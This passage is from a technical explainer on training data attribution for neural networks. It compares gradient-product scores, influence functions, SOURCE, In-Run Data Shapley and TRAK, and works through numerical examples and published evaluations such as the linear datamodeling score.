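the product of the test gradient and the training gradient at the final parameters. The influence function (1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ gives the same ranking if the identity matrix replaces the curvature matrix H, because multiplying a gradient by the identity matrix leaves it unchanged. Grad-Dot therefore treats every direction in parameter space as equally easy to move in.

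Wei and colleagues derive Grad-Dot as an approximation to training the final model slightly further, with and without one example. They expand the training loss around the final parameters and add a penalty for moving away from them. This gives Grad-Dot if the expansion includes only the slope of the loss, and an influence function if it also includes the curvature.

Some papers use the name "TracIn" for Grad-Dot. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, credits Grad-Dot to Charpiat and colleagues and describes it as the special case of TracIn that uses only the final checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also use only the final checkpoint but report the results as "TracIn", so a poor result in either paper is evidence about Grad-Dot, not about summing over a training run.

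An example's Grad-Dot score with itself is the squared length of its gradient. A popular variant, Grad-Cos, divides by the lengths of both gradients, so it measures only the angle between them. Grad-Cos can't distinguish examples by self-influence, because the angle between a gradient and itself is always zero and every example therefore scores 1.

### GraNd and EL2N

GraNd also starts from a single training step, but it averages over training runs instead of adding over time. Paul and colleagues consider how much the loss on some other example z* could change in a step if zⱼ were missing from it. To first order, that change is the step size times the product of two gradients, and a product of two vectors can never exceed the product of their lengths:

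change in the loss on z* ≤ η ‖∇L(z*; θₜ)‖ ‖∇L(zⱼ; θₜ)‖.

The length of the gradient on z* is the same whichever training example is missing, so only the other length matters for the ranking. This gives the score

GraNd(zⱼ) = E‖∇L(zⱼ; θₜ)‖,

where E is the average over runs with different random starts and data orders. An example with a low score can have only a small effect on any other example in that step. A high score guarantees nothing, because the gradients of other examples may cancel it.

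EL2N simplifies GraNd for classifiers. The gradient of the usual loss is a sum over the labels, in which each label contributes its error times the gradient of its logit. If the logit gradients are roughly perpendicular and about equally long for all examples, the length of the whole gradient is proportional to the length of the error vector, and the score becomes

EL2N(zⱼ) = E‖p − y‖.

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. Suppose a network gives three labels the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the recorded label has probability 0.7, the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and its length is 0.37. If the recorded label has probability 0.1, the error is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), and its length is 1.16. The maximum length is √2, or about 1.41, when the network gives probability 1 to a label other than the recorded one. Computing the length takes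 one pass through the network per picture and no gradients.

Paul and colleagues average both scores over ten training runs. They suspect that this works better than a single run because it removes the peculiarities of particular parameters. The networks also need some training before they are scored. An earlier version of the paper reported surprisingly good results for GraNd at initialization, before any training, but Kirsch traced these results to a bug in Flax, the library that Paul and colleagues had used. In the corrected paper, GraNd at initialization performs badly.

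One can compute a gradient length or error length from a single final model, but the result is not GraNd or EL2N as Paul and colleagues defined them. Also, most training errors are close to zero by the end of training.

An older alternative, the forgetting score of Toneva and colleagues, counts how often the network goes from classifying an example correctly to getting it wrong during a single training run. This count must be recorded during training because the finished network doesn't contain it. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the ranking of examples settled after about 75 epochs.

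### When curvature can stand in for the training path

TracIn adds up a training point's estimated effects on the test loss over the steps of training, while an influence function uses the curvature of the loss to predict where training would end if that point's weight changed. We can work out when the two agree using a quadratic loss.

Take a single direction in parameter space in which the average loss has curvature c, and measure the position θ from the optimum. Now give one example a little extra weight ε. If its gradient in this direction is g, which we treat as constant, the loss becomes ½cθ² + εgθ. Starting from the old optimum at θ = 0, each step of gradient descent gives

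θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηc)θₜ − ηεg.

So each step adds a push of −ηεg and multiplies everything that earlier steps had built up by 1 − ηc. After T steps, the pushes form a geometric series that adds up to

θ_T = −εg × [1 − (1 − ηc)ᵀ] / c,

where the raised T is a power. With many directions, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the curvature matrix.

The influence function replaces the fraction with 1/c, its limit as the number of training steps grows. If we add up the pushes and ignore the shrinkage, we get ηT instead. For a step size of 0.1 and 20 steps, the multipliers are as follows.

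| Curvature c | Actual response after 20 steps | Influence function | Summed gradients | Influence function with damping 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (steep) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 (flat) | 1.98 | 100 | 2 | 1.96 |

In the steep direction, the parameter settles at its new optimum within a few steps, so the influence function is right. The summed gradients are ten times too large because they leave out that each step undoes half of what the previous steps built up. In the flat direction, each step undoes almost none of the earlier change, so the sum is right and the influence function is 50 times too large. Training would need about 2,300 steps to reach 90% of the response that the influence function predicts.

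TracIn counts the change in loss that each push causes at the time, even if later steps undo it. The tenfold excess in the steep direction is therefore correct for what TracIn measures, but it becomes an error when someone uses the score to predict how the finished model would differ without the example.

The last column of the table shows that damping can correct most of the influence function's error. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) find in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that training for T steps acts much like damping of 1/(ηT), which is 0.5 in this example. With that damping, the estimate is at most about a quarter too low at any curvature. Curvature at one point can therefore approximate the effect of the training path fairly well, if the analyst knows roughly how many steps training took and how large they were. For 10,000 steps of size 0.1, the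 formula gives a damping of 0.001, which happens to be the value used most often in the 2022 study that introduced the proximal objective.

But the parabola is a favourable case because its curvature never changes, the example's gradient stays constant, and training starts at an optimum. A real run starts from random parameters, and both the gradients and the curvature can change a lot by the end.

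### What the last checkpoint hides

Gradients can shrink most for the examples that a network has memorised. Suppose only one training example affects a particular parameter, which equals the difference between the logits of the example's two possible labels. The parameter starts at zero, so the recorded label has probability p = 0.5, and training on the example raises p towards 1.

The gradient has length 1 − p. With no other examples contributing, the curvature of the average loss for this parameter is p(1 − p)/n. Without damping, the self-influence, including its factor of 1/n, is therefore

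(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)] = (1 − p)/p.

With the other label, it would be p/(1 − p). The parametric complexity in IF-COMP, which Ng and colleagues define as the average of these values weighted by the network's own probabilities, is

p × (1 − p)/p + (1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = 1.

| Probability of the recorded label | Squared gradient | Self-influence, with the factor 1/n | Parametric complexity | TracIn self-influence over all steps so far |
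|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.69 |

The last column sums over all training steps and assumes each step is small. Since no other example moves this parameter, the example's own steps account for the entire fall in its loss. Retraining without the example would raise its loss by the same amount, because the parameter would stay at zero. By the end of training, the network has almost fully memorised the example, but the example's squared gradient is almost zero. An ordinary frog with a probability of 0.99 on its label has thousands of other frogs supporting that label, yet its squared gradient would be 100 times larger if its logits were equally sensitive to the parameters.

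Real networks are rarely this extreme. They usually take longer to fit mislabeled points, so the gradients of those points may still be larger than average when training stops. But the example shows why an early checkpoint can be more useful than the last one, and why a long, successful run can make simple one-model scores worse.

The parametric complexity does not vanish here because it also depends on the label the network did not predict. Without the last simplification in IF-COMP, it would be log 2, the maximum for two labels, which correctly reflects that the network could fit either one. However, this requires weak damping. With 50,000 training examples and p = 0.999, the curvature is 2 × 10⁻⁸. Damping of 10⁻¹², which Ng and colleagues used for ResNet-18, leaves the parametric complexity at almost exactly 1, but damping of 0.001 reduces it to 0.00002.

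Changing the loss is another way to keep the gradient from vanishing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compute gradients of the negative log-odds,

−log [p / (1 − p)],

in place of the usual −log p. The usual gradient equals the log-odds gradient times 1 − p, so the change removes the factor that goes to zero. In the example above, the log-odds gradient has length 1 at every stage of training.

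To test this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, each of which appeared in 50 documents. For a question about each fact, they scored all the documents by Grad-Dot and counted how many of the right 50 ranked in the top 50. The share was 1% with gradients of the usual loss and 35% with log-odds gradients. It reached 100% when they used log-odds gradients and scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens (words or word fragments). The final model therefore still contains some of the information that the vanishing gradient hides. Log-odds gradients may not help to find wrong labels, however, because they leave out the factor 1 − p, which also reflects how badly the network predicts the recorded label.

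### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Bae, Lin and colleagues' method, SOURCE, takes account of both the steps and the shrinkage, but needs only a few checkpoints. It starts from an exact technique called unrolling, which follows each push through all of the later steps. In many dimensions, a push at step k reaches the end of training as

−η (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{k+1}) gₖ,

where each H is the curvature matrix for one later step and gₖ is the example's gradient at step k. This is the same shrinkage as in the parabola, except that the gradient and the curvature may now change. Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every step, and the largest network on which anyone had tried it, as far as Bae and colleagues knew, had 300,000 parameters.

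SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant on average within each one. For a segment of K steps, the pushes in a direction of curvature c add up to

[1 − exp(−ηKc)] / c

times the average gradient. Every later segment then multiplies this by its own exp(−ηKc). The total is the sum of what survives from all the segments.

Suppose a run has two segments of 20 steps each, again with a step size of 0.1, and the curvature is the same in both. The second segment reduces the effect of the first by a factor of about 22,000 in the steep direction, but by only 2% in the flat direction. An example seen only in the first segment therefore has almost no lasting effect in the steep direction, but keeps nearly all of its effect in the flat direction. An ordinary influence function would give it the same score as an identical example from the second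 segment.

This makes SOURCE suitable for training in stages, such as general training followed by fine-tuning on different data. Applying an influence function to the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. Bae and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails for the earlier data, because networks forget some of what they learned.

The SOURCE experiments used six checkpoints. SOURCE fits EK-FAC and computes training gradients at each one, so it took six times as much computation as an influence function. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment of training and performs these steps once per segment. Neither version requires knowing exactly when an example appeared, because SOURCE estimates the average effect over possible orders within a segment. In the experiments, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence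 functions did.

SOURCE is nearly the same as an influence function with damping of 1/(ηT) when it uses a single segment and replaces the segment's averages with values from the final model. Any further advantage must come from changes in the gradients and curvature during training, or from differences in the data between stages. The checkpoints contain that information, and someone with only the final model cannot reconstruct it from the formula.

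### Recording gradients during training

Training already computes gradients for the examples in each batch, then averages them and discards the individual values. A developer can keep some of this information during training instead of saving checkpoints and recomputing the gradients later.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives the average of what they would add to every possible group of the others. Applying this rule directly to training data means training on a huge number of subsets. In-Run Data Shapley instead applies the rule to each training step, with the change in loss on a validation example as the payoff. To first order, each training example in the batch changes that loss by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, so its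 Shapley value is its own gradient product. Adding these values over the run gives the step-by-step version of TracIn, which uses every step instead of only the saved checkpoints.

A second-order version adds a term for interactions within the batch, so an example gets less credit if similar examples push the parameters in the same direction. For GPT-2, a small language model, the first-order formula predicted the change in loss at each step with less than 10% error, and the second-order formula with less than 4%.

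The method is fast because it never builds the gradients of individual examples. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of two lists, the inputs a to the layer and the gradients δ at its outputs. The product of two examples' gradients is then

(a₁ · a₂)(δ₁ · δ₂).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. If the validation example is in the same batch, one pass produces all four lists. With this setup, first-order scores added very little to training time, while second-order scores roughly doubled it.

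The developer has to choose the validation data before training starts, because the scores for one validation example can't be used for another. *Traceprop* avoids this by storing a compressed version of each example's gradient, which it can later compare with the gradient of any test example. It compresses the input and output lists with small random matrices that approximately preserve products between gradients. In the same pass, it also collects the statistics needed for a curvature correction like EK-FAC's.

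Recording gradients with *Traceprop* added 2.6% to fine-tuning time for a language model with one billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. The best existing tool added 10.7% and 27.0%. These figures are for LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of the model fixed, so they do not measure how much time recording would add when training a whole model. In one direct comparison, gradients that *Traceprop* recorded during training worked about as well as gradients from the final checkpoint, so its advantage is speed rather than a better account of the training path.

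The formulas also depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into training steps. TracIn's formula is for plain gradient descent, though Pruthi and colleagues note that it should change for other optimizers. Most large models are trained with Adam, which averages recent gradients and takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used retraining to estimate Shapley values for the same data and network under both optimizers, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. Part of that disagreement is probably noise, since retraining-based values are unstable even when the optimizer stays the same.

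The evidence is less clear on how badly the plain formula fails when a model trains with Adam. Ding and colleagues report the correlation between its scores and the true contributions as about 0.11 in their abstract but about 0.74 in their list of contributions. Their formula, which includes Adam's adjustments, reached more than 0.99. Wang and colleagues had used the plain formula as an approximation for Adam and considered it effective in practice.

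None of these recordings help someone who downloads a finished model, unless the developer made them during training and released them too.

### Data order and the stage of training

Suppose a network saw two identical copies of an example, one at the start of training and one at the end. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out that an influence function must give both copies the same score, because the score depends only on the example and the final parameters. The same is true of Grad-Dot, self-influence and IF-COMP. TracInCP also gives the two copies the same score, even though it uses earlier checkpoints.

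Their actual effects can be very different. In the parabola with 20 steps, a push from the first step goes through 19 later steps. Each of those steps halves the push in the steep direction, so only about two millionths of it remains at the end. In the flat direction, 98% remains. A push from the last step remains in full in both directions.

Wang and colleagues define the effect of one appearance of an example as the change in the final test loss if training skips the example at that step and then continues with the same batches. They approximate this change by working backwards from the end of the run, using gradients stored at every step. They applied the method to a language model with 410 million parameters. Data from a very short period at the start had a large effect on the final model, data from a long middle period had much less, and the effect of later data rose gradually towards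 the end. An analyst therefore cannot correct a one-model score just by giving more weight to later data.

An example's influence can change from helpful to harmful during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small linear network to predict the features of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. The example "dog" at first helped the network with "sparrow", since both are animals, but became harmful once the network began to separate mammals from birds.

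Lee and colleagues found this pattern with a Bayesian influence function at successive checkpoints and confirmed it by retraining without "dog". They also removed examples for short periods, and the loss changed most when the removal coincided with the peak in estimated influence. The final checkpoint alone would show only the relationship at the end of training, which could have the opposite sign from the one that helped the network learn about sparrows. The network is a toy, but they also found sudden changes in influence between tokens during language model training.

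The final parameters can still contain traces of the training order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters on six datasets in sequence. The datasets differed only in the people they described, who were given invented names. A linear classifier could then tell from the network's internal activations whether a name came from the first or the last dataset, with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

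The classifier has to learn from names whose dataset is already known, and it recovers the stage of training rather than the effect of any one example. It also seems to track the latest exposure more closely than the first, because training on an earlier dataset again moved its names to the recent end of the scale. Still, the direction that separated the last two datasets also put the earlier ones in the right order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that someone who can fine-tune a downloaded model might use their own data to find such a direction and learn something from it about the order of the original training data.

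## Tests against models that were retrained or trained further

An influence score predicts how a network's output would change if the training data changed. Researchers can test that prediction by changing the data, training again and measuring the output. The result depends on where the new training starts. Retraining from new random parameters measures what an example contributes, while training the finished network further measures how sensitive that network is to the example.

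For a straight-line fit, both tests give the same answer. Wei and colleagues point out that a strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so training ends there from any starting point. Without the point (4, 0) in the earlier example, the slope becomes 1 whether the fit starts from zero or from the old slope of 0.467. Training a network can end at many different sets of weights, so the two tests can give very different answers. Suppose a network has memorised a picture of a frog labelled "truck". Retraining without the picture gives a network that never learned the wrong label. Further training without it may change very little, because training on the other pictures may not undo the memorised label.

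### Further training as a reference standard

To measure how sensitive a finished network is to zᵢ, Wei and colleagues train it further without zᵢ, train it for equally long on all the data, and compare the losses on a test example z′:

aᵢ = E[L(z′; θ₋ᵢ(ξ)) − L(z′; θ₊(ξ))].

Here θ₊ and θ₋ᵢ are the parameters after further training with and without zᵢ, ξ is the random order of the examples, and E is the average over many orders. The subtraction corrects for non-convergence, and the averaging removes the effect of any particular order.

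In their main experiments, they subtracted the average result over all the left-out examples. Subtracting the result for the full data instead had given noisy results on two datasets. They used the same orders for every left-out example, so each correction subtracts a single number from all the values for a given test example. The choice of correction therefore affects the signs of the values but not how the examples rank.

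| Data | Task | Network | Examples left out, one at a time | Longest further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Predict strength | Two hidden layers | 100 | 500 epochs |
| Energy | Predict energy efficiency | Two hidden layers | 100 | 500 epochs |
| FICO | Predict credit risk | Two hidden layers | 100 | 200 epochs |
| Folktables | Predict income above $50,000 | Two hidden layers | 100 | 25 epochs |
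| CIFAR-10 | Classify photographs | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 epochs |
| SST-2 | Classify sentiment of text | BERT | 50 | 1 epoch |

Wei and colleagues used 100 random orders for each left-out example. For SST-2, reference values for 50 training examples required 5,000 training runs of about 12 minutes each, or 1,000 hours on a graphics processor.

They compared these values with the scores from eight methods. Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos use only gradients. The other six also use curvature: conjugate gradients, LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix, LiSSA with the Hessian, EK-FAC, a fast approximation called DataInf, and TRAK computed from a single model. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the scores are proportional to the reference values. Because the reference values average zero, unrelated scores have a similarity near 0.

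On the tabular data, Grad-Dot was among the closest methods at the start, but its agreement fell with further training. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix held steady or improved, but never matched the gradient products at their best. LiSSA with the Hessian was consistently worse. EK-FAC matched or beat LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2 but did worse on the other three datasets. DataInf gave nearly the same scores as Grad-Dot, which suggests its curvature correction is very small. TRAK from a single model agreed poorly.

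The quadratic example in the previous section leads us to expect the fall in Grad-Dot's agreement, because gradient products ignore how later steps undo earlier ones. But the comparison may understate how well influence functions agree with the reference. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA used damping of 0.01, and Wei and colleagues found that agreement improved as they raised it. If T steps of size η act like damping of 1/(ηT), then ten epochs of further training on CIFAR-10, with a step size of 0.04, correspond to damping of about 0.026, and one epoch to about 0.26. Damping of 0.01 therefore suits a longer period of further training than the reference used.

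All the methods agreed much less with the reference on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On SST-2, almost all of the left-out examples had values near zero, and the same two examples had the most influence on nearly every test example. One was "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", which is negative although "hits" is normally a positive word. When only one or two values are large, a method that estimates them poorly has a low similarity to the reference. Averaging over more orders would probably not help much, since most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20.

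Even a perfect estimate of these values would not always be useful for finding mislabeled examples. Wei and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels among the left-out examples and used the reference values themselves to find the flipped labels. The AUROC was 99.5% on SST-2, 75.8% on FICO and 62.7% on Folktables.

They also compared the scores with leave-one-out retraining on Concrete and Energy and found almost no correlation. They conclude that gradient-based methods measure sensitivity better than contribution. The scores do better at measuring contribution in tests that remove many examples at once.

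### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one example usually changes a network very little, while changing the random start can change it a lot. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) avoids much of this problem by using large random subsets of the training data. Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 together with TRAK.

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each time.
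2. Train one or more networks on each subset, and average their outputs for a test example.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs.
5. Repeat for many test examples and average the correlations.

Suppose a method gives four training examples scores of 4 (A), 2 (B), 1 (C) and −3 (D) for one test picture. The output is the log-odds of the right label. The four examples form six subsets of two.

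| Subset | Sum of scores | Actual output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 2.9 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 3.1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 2.2 | 3 | 3 |
| A, D | 1 | 1.6 | 4 | 4 |
| B, D | −1 | 0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| C, D | −2 | 0.9 | 6 | 5 |

The method's ranking is correct except for two swapped neighbouring pairs, so its rank correlation is 0.89. An LDS of 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the subsets for every test picture, and random scores would give an LDS of about 0.

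The test gives some information about individual examples even though it doesn't remove them one at a time. If the examples' true effects add up, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual outputs over all subsets equals the correlation between the scores and the true effects over all examples. The LDS uses rank correlation instead, which is usually close to the ordinary correlation.

Bae and colleagues varied the size of the subsets when they tested SOURCE. The LDS of every method fell sharply when the subsets left out only one example. For linear models that they solved exactly, influence functions instead became more accurate as fewer examples were left out. An exact solution does not depend on a random start, so this supports the view that training noise causes much of the poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining in networks.

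### How much of the result is training noise

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse measure this noise. They compare how much a network's output varies between runs on the same subset (the noise) with how much the average output varies between subsets (the signal). If λ is the ratio of the two variances and R is the number of runs per subset, then

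measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

With λ = 3.43 and five runs, even perfect scores would reach a correlation of only 0.77. The table gives the median ratio over test examples for three tasks and the highest correlation possible at that ratio. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Data and model | Networks trained | Noise-to-signal ratio | Highest correlation, one run | Highest correlation, five runs |
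|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 12,000 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI, BERT | 8,000 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

An LDS of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 could therefore be a better result than 0.5 on QNLI, depending on how many runs were used to compute it. ResNet-9 is probably noisier because it starts from random parameters, whereas BERT and GPT-2 start from pretrained ones. The WikiText-2 figure also excludes any shift that a random seed causes equally across all subsets, since that does not affect the LDS.

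These ratios also show how hard it is to test scores by leave-one-out retraining. If effects add up, leaving out one of 50,000 pictures produces a signal whose variance is 12,500 times smaller than the variance from training on random halves. With the same noise as in the CIFAR-10 test, it would take about 43,000 runs per picture to average the noise down to the size of the signal. A near-zero correlation with leave-one-out retraining is therefore weak evidence that a score is unrelated to contribution.

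Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrained networks. The rank correlation also comes out too low on average when there are few subsets, and they correct this smaller error too. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this second correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

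The attribution scores are noisy too. A score from one network has a part that would be similar for any network trained on the same data, and a part that is peculiar to that network. Averaging the scores from E independently trained networks shrinks the peculiar part, so that

LDS with E networks ≈ limit / √(1 + c/E),

where c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores and the limit is the LDS for an endless supply of networks. Vary and colleagues tested this on influence functions with EK-FAC at final checkpoints, TracIn, SOURCE and TRAK. Forecasts from two sets of scores, or five for the noisier one-model TRAK scores on CIFAR-10, came within 0.008 of the measured LDS for larger groups. EK-FAC scores averaged over ten final models reached an LDS of 0.464 on WikiText-2.

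### Better curvature, more checkpoints or more runs

A method can improve by using curvature, using more checkpoints from one run, or averaging over independent runs. Someone with a single final model can use only curvature. Bae and colleagues report results for an image network trained on FashionMNIST that help separate these three gains, with margins of error of 0.03 or less.

| Method | What it uses from each run | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs |
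|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in last hidden layer | Final model | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | Final model | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Final model | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | Six checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA | Every training step | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | Six checkpoints | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints | 0.46 | 0.53 |

There is strong evidence that including curvature improves predictions of retraining. TracIn and SOURCE used checkpoints from the same stages of training, but SOURCE, which includes curvature, had more than twice the LDS. HYDRA follows an example through every training step but treats curvature as zero, and it predicted the results of retraining less well than influence functions, which include curvature but use only the final model. These results do not show that TracIn fails at its own aim, which is to measure how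 much an example lowered the loss during training.

More checkpoints also seem to help. Influence functions computed at the final model reached an LDS of 0.30, while SOURCE reached 0.46 using six checkpoints from one run. Both methods used EK-FAC, but the influence functions used damping of only 10⁻⁸, whereas SOURCE limits the effect of flat directions according to the number and size of the training steps. Some of the gain may come from this limit, which an analyst could imitate with stronger damping at the final model. SOURCE usually improved when it divided training into three segments instead of one, which suggests that the checkpoints contain extra information.

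That information matters most when the final model is not at a minimum. Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on versions of Concrete and FashionMNIST with some values or labels corrupted. TracIn did better than influence functions, and SOURCE did better than both. In another test, they trained networks on one dataset and then on a second, such as digits rotated by a different angle, and traced the final predictions back to the first dataset. In these two kinds of test, SOURCE with one training run usually did better than the other methods with ten runs.

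Averaging influence functions over independent runs improved them about as much as using checkpoints did. With the final models from ten runs, they reached 0.45, almost the same as SOURCE with one run. Applying Vary and colleagues' formula to these figures gives rough limits of 0.49 for influence functions, 0.54 for SOURCE and 0.21 for TracIn. TracIn is almost at its limit with one run, so its errors must be much the same in every run, and averaging cannot remove them.

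Averaging scores over independent runs raises LDS partly because LDS compares scores with the average output of many retrained networks, so anything peculiar to the scored network lowers the result. Someone who wants to know why one downloaded network makes a mistake may care about those peculiarities, whereas averaged scores better explain how networks trained the same way behave on average.

Retraining many networks can also produce poor scores. Bae and colleagues trained 512 networks on random halves of the data and scored each example by the difference between networks trained with and without it. These scores had an LDS of 0.11, compared with 0.30 for EK-FAC on one final model. So many examples changed at once that 512 networks were too few to isolate each example's effect.

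With ten runs, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10. Bae and colleagues also tested each method's top-ranked examples on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test pictures that the network classified correctly, they removed the training pictures with the highest scores, retrained three times and checked whether the network misclassified the test picture. Removing the pictures chosen by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the other methods. LDS adds up thousands of scores, so a method can do well on it without correctly identifying the few most important examples.

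### What TRAK gets right

TRAK stands out in the table because its LDS more than tripled with ten runs. It is an influence function with several shortcuts, which Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse one at a time. TRAK first treats the network as linear around its trained parameters. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it from d numbers, one per parameter, to a much smaller number k. Finally, it estimates how the prediction for a test example would change without training example i:

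eᵢ φ′ᵀ(ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹φᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

φ′ and φᵢ are the compressed gradients of the test and training examples, Φ contains those of all training examples, eᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output, W contains the loss curvatures, and hᵢ is the leverage. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ is the same leverage correction as in the earlier Newton step. TRAK leaves out W and this division because neither made much difference in its developers' tests.

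Tong and colleagues prove their main results for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The error from treating the model as linear can be as large as the influence itself, so TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of examples. It can still separate very influential examples from unimportant ones, because the linear model's estimates stay large for examples closely related to the test example and are much smaller for unrelated ones. The last step, which involves the division by 1 − hᵢ, adds hardly any error.

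Too much compression can make a training example's influence on its own prediction, which should be large, hard to distinguish from its influence on an unrelated test example. Compression reduces the first to about k/d of its original size, but the second only to about √(k/d). Tong and colleagues tested this on a three-class problem with 200 parameters. The table divides the 5th percentile of examples' influence on themselves by the 95th percentile of their influence on unrelated examples. A ratio above 1 means that the two groups hardly overlap.

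| Influence estimate | Low self value ÷ high unrelated value |
|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 1.66 |
| Linear model, no compression | 1.49 |
| Compressed to 75% | 1.42 |
| Compressed to 50% | 1.11 |
| Compressed to 25% | 0.89 |
| Compressed to 10% | 0.42 |

Real uses of TRAK compress gradients far more. Vary and colleagues used 20,480 numbers per gradient for ResNet-9, which has millions of parameters, so k was well under 1% of d. This heavy compression is a plausible reason why one set of TRAK scores is so noisy and why averaging over several, each with a new random matrix, helps so much. It does not show that TRAK fails there, because how much compression is safe also depends on the size of the true parameters, and the main proofs do not cover networks with more parameters than examples.

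### Scores from substitute and untrained models

Someone who cannot download a network's parameters can train a substitute on the same data and use it to score the examples. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with TRAK, computing the LDS against retrained copies of the original network. For a ResNet-9 that classifies cats and dogs, they trained one copy on each of 50 random subsets of the training data.

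| Substitute for ResNet-9 | Size relative to the original | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| Wider version | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| Smaller version | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

Close variants worked almost as well as the same design, and a very small ResNet kept about two-thirds of its LDS. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing the general type of network matters more than knowing its size. But ResNet-18, which is also a ResNet, did worse than a simple convolutional network, which complicates this conclusion. Training the substitute to imitate the original's outputs made little difference; two networks can give similar predictions and still have very different gradients.

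Attribution scores can be informative even when computed from a model that was not trained on the data. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, TRAK scores had an LDS of 0.161 when computed from the fine-tuned model and 0.182 when computed from the original GPT-2. TRAK, TracIn and influence functions also had an LDS above zero when computed from networks with random parameters. The gradients of these networks still depend on the inputs and labels, so they can reflect which examples are similar.

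This makes LDS weak evidence about a particular trained network. The original GPT-2 contains no trace of how fine-tuning on WikiText-2 went, yet its scores predicted the retrained models slightly better. Zhang and colleagues also note that LDS tests whether scores fit a type of model and a training procedure, whereas methods such as TracIn are meant to explain a single run.

### Why self-scores need a different test

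These experiments are only weak evidence about self-influence, because they measure effects on test examples. In an LDS test on CIFAR-10, each prediction is the sum of 25,000 training images' effects on a test image. A method could get a high LDS and still give poor estimates of how much each training image affects its own loss. The leverage error described earlier matters most for those estimates.

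The theory of TRAK shows that an example's influence on itself stands out from its influence on unrelated examples. It does not fill this gap, because a ranking by self-influence only compares self-influences with each other. In the three-class test, treating the model as linear made typical self-influences 60% to 80% too large, although examples with larger actual self-influence still tended to rank higher. Compression then quickly made the ranking less accurate.

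Testing self-scores by further training has its own difficulty. Wei and colleagues mention a reviewer's point that sensitivity is hard to measure once a network has saturated on an example, which is the vanishing-gradient problem from the previous section. The network could therefore show little sensitivity to the memorised frog, even though it would never have learned the wrong label without training on that image.

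Neither standard applies directly to IF-COMP, because its score does not predict how a network's output changes when an example is missing. The closest test of it is still the refitting experiment by Ng and colleagues, which used pictures from outside the training set.

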